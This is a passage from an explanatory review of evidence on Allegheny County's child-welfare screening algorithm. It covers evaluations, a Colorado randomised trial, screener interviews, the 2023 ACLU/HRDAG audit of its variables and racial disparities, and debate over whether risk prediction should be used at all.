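The county had already commissioned an evaluation from two Stanford researchers, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, who reported in 2019. They used interrupted time series, a method that projects the trend from before a change and compares it with what happened afterwards. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services, they found a 32% reduction in the screening gap, close to the 31% in the 2026 paper. But Rittenhouse and colleagues note that the evaluation had only 17 months of follow-up and limited power to detect effects. The evaluation also found that screen-in decisions became more accurate mainly for white children, which Cheng and colleagues say may have worsened disparities in accuracy.

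A randomised trial avoids the problem of trends because chance decides which families receive a score. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports such a trial in a Colorado county, using a similar tool also built by Vaithianathan and colleagues. The trial randomised 4,681 children by household between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers could see a score from 1 to 20 for families in one group but not the other. The tool did not trigger a default investigation at any score.

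Children in the group with scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, though this estimate is significant only at the 10% level. A broader index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment was also lower in this group, and that result is significant at the 5% level.

The evidence on race is much more limited, because only about 170 of the children were Black. Among children with below-median scores, social workers without the tool investigated Black children 60 percentage points more often than other children. With the tool, the rates were similar, but the smallest group in this comparison had only 23 children. Across all scores, the tool lowered the screen-in rate for Black children by an estimated 13 percentage points, but the estimate is imprecise. The racial gap in the harm index also shrank, though chance could explain the change. Earlier drafts reported a highly significant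 joint result for disparities by race, ethnicity, sex and income. Grimon and Mills withdrew that result after tracing it to their misuse of a statistical command.

Like the Pittsburgh studies, the trial indicates that people using a score probably do better than the score alone on both equity and children's outcomes. It gives weaker support to the claim that the Allegheny tool narrowed the screening gap, because the effect in Colorado appeared among low-scoring children and without a default, while in Pittsburgh it appeared mostly among high-scoring referrals, where the default applies.

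### Press and official reaction

In April 2022, the Associated Press reported on the study by Cheng and colleagues, emphasising that the tool had flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for mandatory investigation. That was accurate, and it remains true in the corrected data. But a reader could easily infer that the tool had made the county's decisions more unequal, which the study did not find. County officials called the research hypothetical. That fairly describes the tool-alone policy but not the flags, which were part of the system in use.

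By early June, Oregon's Department of Human Services had decided to stop using its screening algorithm. Rittenhouse and colleagues link the decision to concerns about the effect on Black families and say similar concerns contributed to California's decision to abandon a planned tool. Neither decision was based on evidence that a tool had widened the racial gap in Allegheny County.

In an April 2024 review, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services took a firmer position, stating that the tool "is reducing, not increasing, racial disparities". It cited the 2019 evaluation and early drafts of the Rittenhouse paper and the Colorado trial, but in that part of the review it did not mention the finding by Fogliato and colleagues that the gap had not changed. The review also reported that the tool had cut the screening gap among the highest-risk referrals by 83%. The version that Rittenhouse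 and colleagues published two years later reported a 65% reduction.

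## What do workers, reviewers and auditors say the score leaves out?

Records of past decisions show how often screeners departed from the score, but they rarely show why. To learn their reasons, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) spent about 37 hours over two visits observing and interviewing hotline staff for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*. They interviewed nine call screeners, who take the calls, and four supervisors. They also watched screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a run of the tool, and watched two supervisors make 14 decisions. They asked the staff they observed to think aloud while deciding. Cheng and colleagues evidently drew on the same 13 people, so the two papers are not independent evidence about what screeners think.

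### What guided the screeners

How much staff relied on the score depended on what they knew about the family, what they believed about the tool, pressure from the organisation, and a mismatch between the tool's prediction and their own task.

Staff mostly overrode the score when they knew something that was missing from the data. In one case, a score seemed high mainly because the data included the child's father. The call screener knew that the father was in jail and had no contact with the child. Nothing else suggested immediate danger, so staff overrode the score. In another case, the score was low, but the caller described worrying behaviour by a relative who was visiting the child, so staff sent the referral for investigation. The tool could not account for the visiting relative, so it would have missed this danger even if all its inputs had been correct.

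The county told staff little about how the tool worked, for fear that they would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted, so staff had to guess. They bet on scores before running the tool, or ran it with and without a relative to see what changed. Their guesses were often good, but one call screener told the researchers that allegations had no effect on the score, then added substance abuse and neglect to an old truancy case and saw the score rise. Many also believed that listing more people raised the score. That is true of parents and alleged perpetrators, but in the model itself, having more children lowers the score. However, the tool shows only the highest score among siblings, which tends to raise the displayed score for larger families, so staff who saw high scores for these families weren't necessarily mistaken. The secrecy may not have prevented gaming. One participant, who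 knew that allegations counted, was wary of entering too many in case they raised the score unfairly.

Organisational pressure came partly from monthly meetings where an analytics team discussed how often staff overrode mandatory flags. Nobody knew of a fixed limit on overrides, but some staff felt they had exceeded one in certain months, and some said they occasionally followed a score against their own judgment. The pressure could extend to scores too low to trigger a flag. One call screener told the researchers that the score had never changed a recommendation, but the researchers then watched the same person switch from screening out to screening in after seeing a high score, saying "I have to recommend it". This is only one observation, but it is a reason to be cautious about other staff's statements that the tool played a minor part in their decisions.

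Screeners judge whether a child is safe now, while the tool predicts placement within two years. A supervisor gave the example of a 15- or 16-year-old reported only for truancy, who can get a high score because of the family's history with public services. Some staff rejected using a long-term forecast to make a screening decision. Others were open to it but didn't know how to combine the forecast with their own view of immediate danger. But all four supervisors and some call screeners used the score when they were undecided. One call screener found it useful for reports of a dirty house, where it was hard to tell a real risk from a personal value judgment.

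### What they wanted changed

On the same visits, the team tested ten ideas for redesigning the tool with 12 of the 13 staff and described their reactions in *Why Do I Care What's Similar?* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022). The most popular idea was to let screeners remove a person or a fact from the calculation. All eight people who saw it expected it to help. They wanted to leave out dead relatives, for example, or a father's jail term from ten years ago. To keep themselves accountable, they suggested showing the supervisor both the original and the adjusted score, with a written reason for the change.

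Six of eight also liked the idea of listing which facts the tool had and had not considered. But a call screener who saw "fourth referral" in one of the sketches also wanted to know what the reports contained, since all four might concern the same incident or come from people retaliating against each other.

Reactions to the more statistical displays were mixed. Several people said they would ignore or be confused by a curve showing the uncertainty around a score. They were more interested in a warning that a case was unusual or that data were missing. One call screener remembered a child with serious behavioural health problems who had received treatment in another county. The score was low, presumably because Allegheny County had no record of the treatment, but staff screened the case in anyway.

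Six of nine people saw some use in a display of similar past cases and their outcomes, but a supervisor objected, "I'm not dealing with your neighbor". The same objection applies to every statistical risk score, because they all depend on comparing a family with earlier ones.

These were sketches, so the favourable reactions don't show that the changes would improve decisions. Kawakami and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept an algorithm's errors. Also, if screeners can adjust the score by removing everything they consider irrelevant, it may end up matching their own opinion and could no longer alert them to something they had wrongly dismissed.

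### Predicting removal instead of harm

One call screener told Kawakami and colleagues that the agency's involvement was bound to increase the risk of removal, "because we're the only ones that can remove the children". A court must approve a placement, but the case normally reaches the court through the agency. The county can't observe maltreatment directly, so placement serves as a *proxy outcome*, a recorded event that stands in for it. A model that predicts placement well can still be poor at predicting maltreatment.

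Suppose two groups each have 100 children, 10 of whom are in serious danger. Families in group A use many public services, so officials see more of them. The agency removes 8 of the 10 endangered children in group A, along with 4 who were safe. In group B it removes 4 of the 10 and no others. The placement rates are 12% and 4%, so a model perfectly calibrated to placement would give children in group A three times the average risk of those in group B, although the same share of each group is in danger. Checking the model against placement records would not reveal the mistake, because those records contain it too.

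The proxy can also make a good decision look like an error. If an investigation leads to help that keeps a family together, the high score counts as a false positive because no placement followed. A child may also enter foster care for a reason no screener could have foreseen, such as the death of a single mother. One supervisor therefore proposed judging screening decisions by what happened within 90 days.

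According to Kawakami and colleagues, the tool's builders looked two years ahead because they wanted to balance the screeners' attention to immediate danger with a forecast of longer-term risk. A deputy director of the county's human services department similarly complained in 2018 that screeners wanted to focus on the immediate allegation. This reasoning explains the two-year period better than it explains the choice to predict placement.

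A practical argument for predicting placement is that a model needs a recorded outcome, and the obvious alternatives have similar faults. Re-referral, which version 1 also predicted, depends on who decides to call. Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms* that substantiation, an agency's official finding that maltreatment occurred, is subjective and varies with state law, funding and caseloads. Hospital records, which Grimon and Mills used in Colorado, are a partial check from outside the agency, though they miss most neglect that causes no injury or illness.

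### Fifty papers on child-welfare algorithms

Saxena and colleagues reviewed algorithms across the US child-welfare system, so only some of their findings bear directly on Pittsburgh. They searched five digital libraries with no limit on dates, followed up citations, and kept work that discussed methods, predictors and outcomes in technical detail. They describe the result in their abstract as 50 peer-reviewed publications, but their breakdown lists 43 peer-reviewed papers and 7 agency reports. The set includes the 2018 paper by Chouldechova and colleagues. The lead author coded every paper by its method, predictors and outcome, and consulted the co-authors on unclear cases.

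Of the 50 papers, 28 predicted the risk of future maltreatment and 15 recommended a type of placement for a child. Another five looked for the characteristics of successful placements, and only two matched children with suitable foster parents. The predictors mostly described a family's problems. Thirty papers used a child's traumatic experiences and 26 used the parents' problems and needs, but only 11 used the child's strengths. Only two used information about the agency, such as staff vacancies, and only one used information about the caseworker, such as caseload.

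The proxy problem is worse because the model has no data on agencies. If an overstretched office removes children more readily, a model that uses only family data will attribute the extra removals to the families.

The review recommends basing models on social-work research, designing them with caseworkers and families, and aiming to improve children's lives as well as reduce risk. It also suggests analysing caseworkers' written notes, which might have given the Allegheny tool the information about the jailed father. But notes also contain the writer's assumptions about a family, and a model trained on them could include those assumptions in its scores. The review counts publications, and 23 of the 50 publications discussed systems that researchers had only proposed, so the counts don't show which tools agencies use most often.

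### The 2023 audit

*The Devil is in the Details* examined the Allegheny model itself, whereas the review compared published descriptions. Its auditors came from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns for civil rights, and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit research organisation. According to HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool*, the ACLU became involved when the US Department of Justice grew concerned about the tool's effect on parents with disabilities. The county supplied referral data from 2010 to 2014, the weights of the model in use in July 2021 (a slight update of version 2), and three months of more recent scores. The auditors used these to test how different design choices would have changed the results.

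One such choice is to give a whole household the score of its highest-scoring child. When each child keeps a separate score, similar shares of Black and non-Black families receive each score, except at 1 and 20. Under the household rule for high-risk cases, the tool would have labelled 33% of Black households "high risk", compared with 20% of others. A household counted as Black if the county recorded at least one person on the referral as Black. Black households also scored higher on average than other households with the same number of children, so family size does not account for the difference.

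The household rule is defensible because the county assessed every child on a referral before the tool existed, and one child in danger is enough reason to visit. But the tool could also show screeners each child's score, which would tell them whether the concern was about a teenager or a baby. The auditors also note that the builders measured accuracy per child, although screeners receive one result per household. When measured per household, the tool sometimes had lower accuracy and a higher false positive rate.

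The auditors also examined "ever-in" variables, which record whether a person has ever been in a particular system and which a family can never change. A stay in the county jail counts even if it did not lead to a conviction. These records are common among all referred families, but more so among Black households:

| Anyone on the referral ever recorded in | Black households | Other households |
|---|---|---|
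| Juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |
| County jail | 65% | 40% |
| Public benefits | 97% | 80% |

When the auditors retrained the model without the ever-in variables, its AUC fell only from 0.739 to 0.737. Removing the juvenile probation data had the same small effect. The auditors argue that when two models are about equally accurate, choosing the one that uses these records is a policy decision, although the builders treated it as a technical one.

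This is a good argument for dropping the variables, but doing so would reduce the overall racial difference only slightly. Among referrals listing at least five people, the high-risk rule would have recommended investigating 47.4% of Black households and 30% of others, a gap of 17.4 percentage points. Without the ever-in variables, the gap was still 15.6 points, probably because other predictors carry much of the same information. The families directly concerned would benefit more. Among families with a juvenile probation record, removing that data cut the share labelled high risk by more than 10%.

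On disability, the auditors found people whose data differed only in whether the alleged perpetrator had ever used the county's behavioural health services. Those with such a record scored up to three points higher, enough to move a family from 15 to the flag threshold of 18. Treatment from a private provider would probably not appear in the data, so the difference gives a measure of the unfairness that Eubanks described.

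The auditors asked the county for comment on 23 January and 22 February 2023 and had received none when they published. By then, version 3 of the tool was in use. The auditors did not have the data to test it, but they believed that several of the same design choices still applied.

### Whether to predict risk at all

Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, asked whether agencies should use predictive risk models at all. They held seven online workshops, independently of any agency, with 35 people. Fourteen were parents with experience of the system and 20 had worked or trained in child protection, with some people in both groups. Most participants lived in New York or California. The discussions were about such models in general, not the Allegheny tool.

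Of the 32 people who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that current models would lead to better outcomes, 5 agreed and 8 were neutral. The team recruited many of the parents through an organisation for affected families, so these figures aren't an estimate of wider opinion. Only one former foster youth and one adoptee took part, so the sample includes few of the people child protection is meant to protect.

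Like the Pittsburgh screeners, many participants thought that government records show more about a family's contact with officials than about its parenting. One, who worked for a private provider, said that six open cases meant the agency had failed to help six times. But the two groups would probably disagree about the remedy. The screeners wanted more control over the score, whereas 26 workshop participants did not trust agencies to make unbiased decisions, and only one did. A parent who shares that distrust might think that letting a call screener delete facts from the calculation just gives the agency more power.

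The participants suggested using the data to evaluate agencies, foster homes and services. They also proposed a tool to advise mandated reporters (teachers, doctors and others whom the law requires to report suspected abuse) when a family needs help instead of a report. Some wanted to use predictions to offer families childcare or money, though others feared this would bring more families under surveillance. Several preferred changes that need no algorithm, such as smaller caseloads and better training.

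A risk score may change few decisions even where an agency adopts it. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied screening meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, as part of a randomised trial separate from Grimon and Mills's. The county's tool also predicts placement within two years on a scale from 1 to 20. The team transcribed 41 meetings covering 207 referrals, and workers had access to the score in a random subset of those meetings.

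Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and mostly ignored those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they said the tool relied too much on old records or lacked context. The team found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision. It found no opposition to the tool on principle, so hostility to algorithms doesn't explain why the scores had little effect.

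Staff in Pittsburgh also told Kawakami and colleagues that they generally disregarded scores between about 10 and 14. This may be sensible, since a middling score gives staff little reason to change their minds. Even at a score of 20, a child in Douglas County had only a 35% chance of placement. The transcripts are better evidence than interviews of what staff did with the scores, but they record only the reasons people gave aloud, and they date from soon after the tool's introduction. Pittsburgh's mandatory flag also gives high scores more influence there than in Douglas County.

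If staff ignore much of the scale, making the score slightly more accurate is unlikely to help them much. Researchers at CHI and related conferences have increasingly looked for other uses of the technology. Kawakami and colleagues suggest a tool that helps call screeners explain their evidence to supervisors, and Stapleton and colleagues want researchers to work with affected families, even if that means opposing agencies. Most of these ideas are still proposals. An agency in Kansas has tried one, matching children with foster parents, and Saxena and colleagues report that it led to more stable placements. But matching begins only after the decision to remove a child, so it can't help a screener decide which families to investigate.
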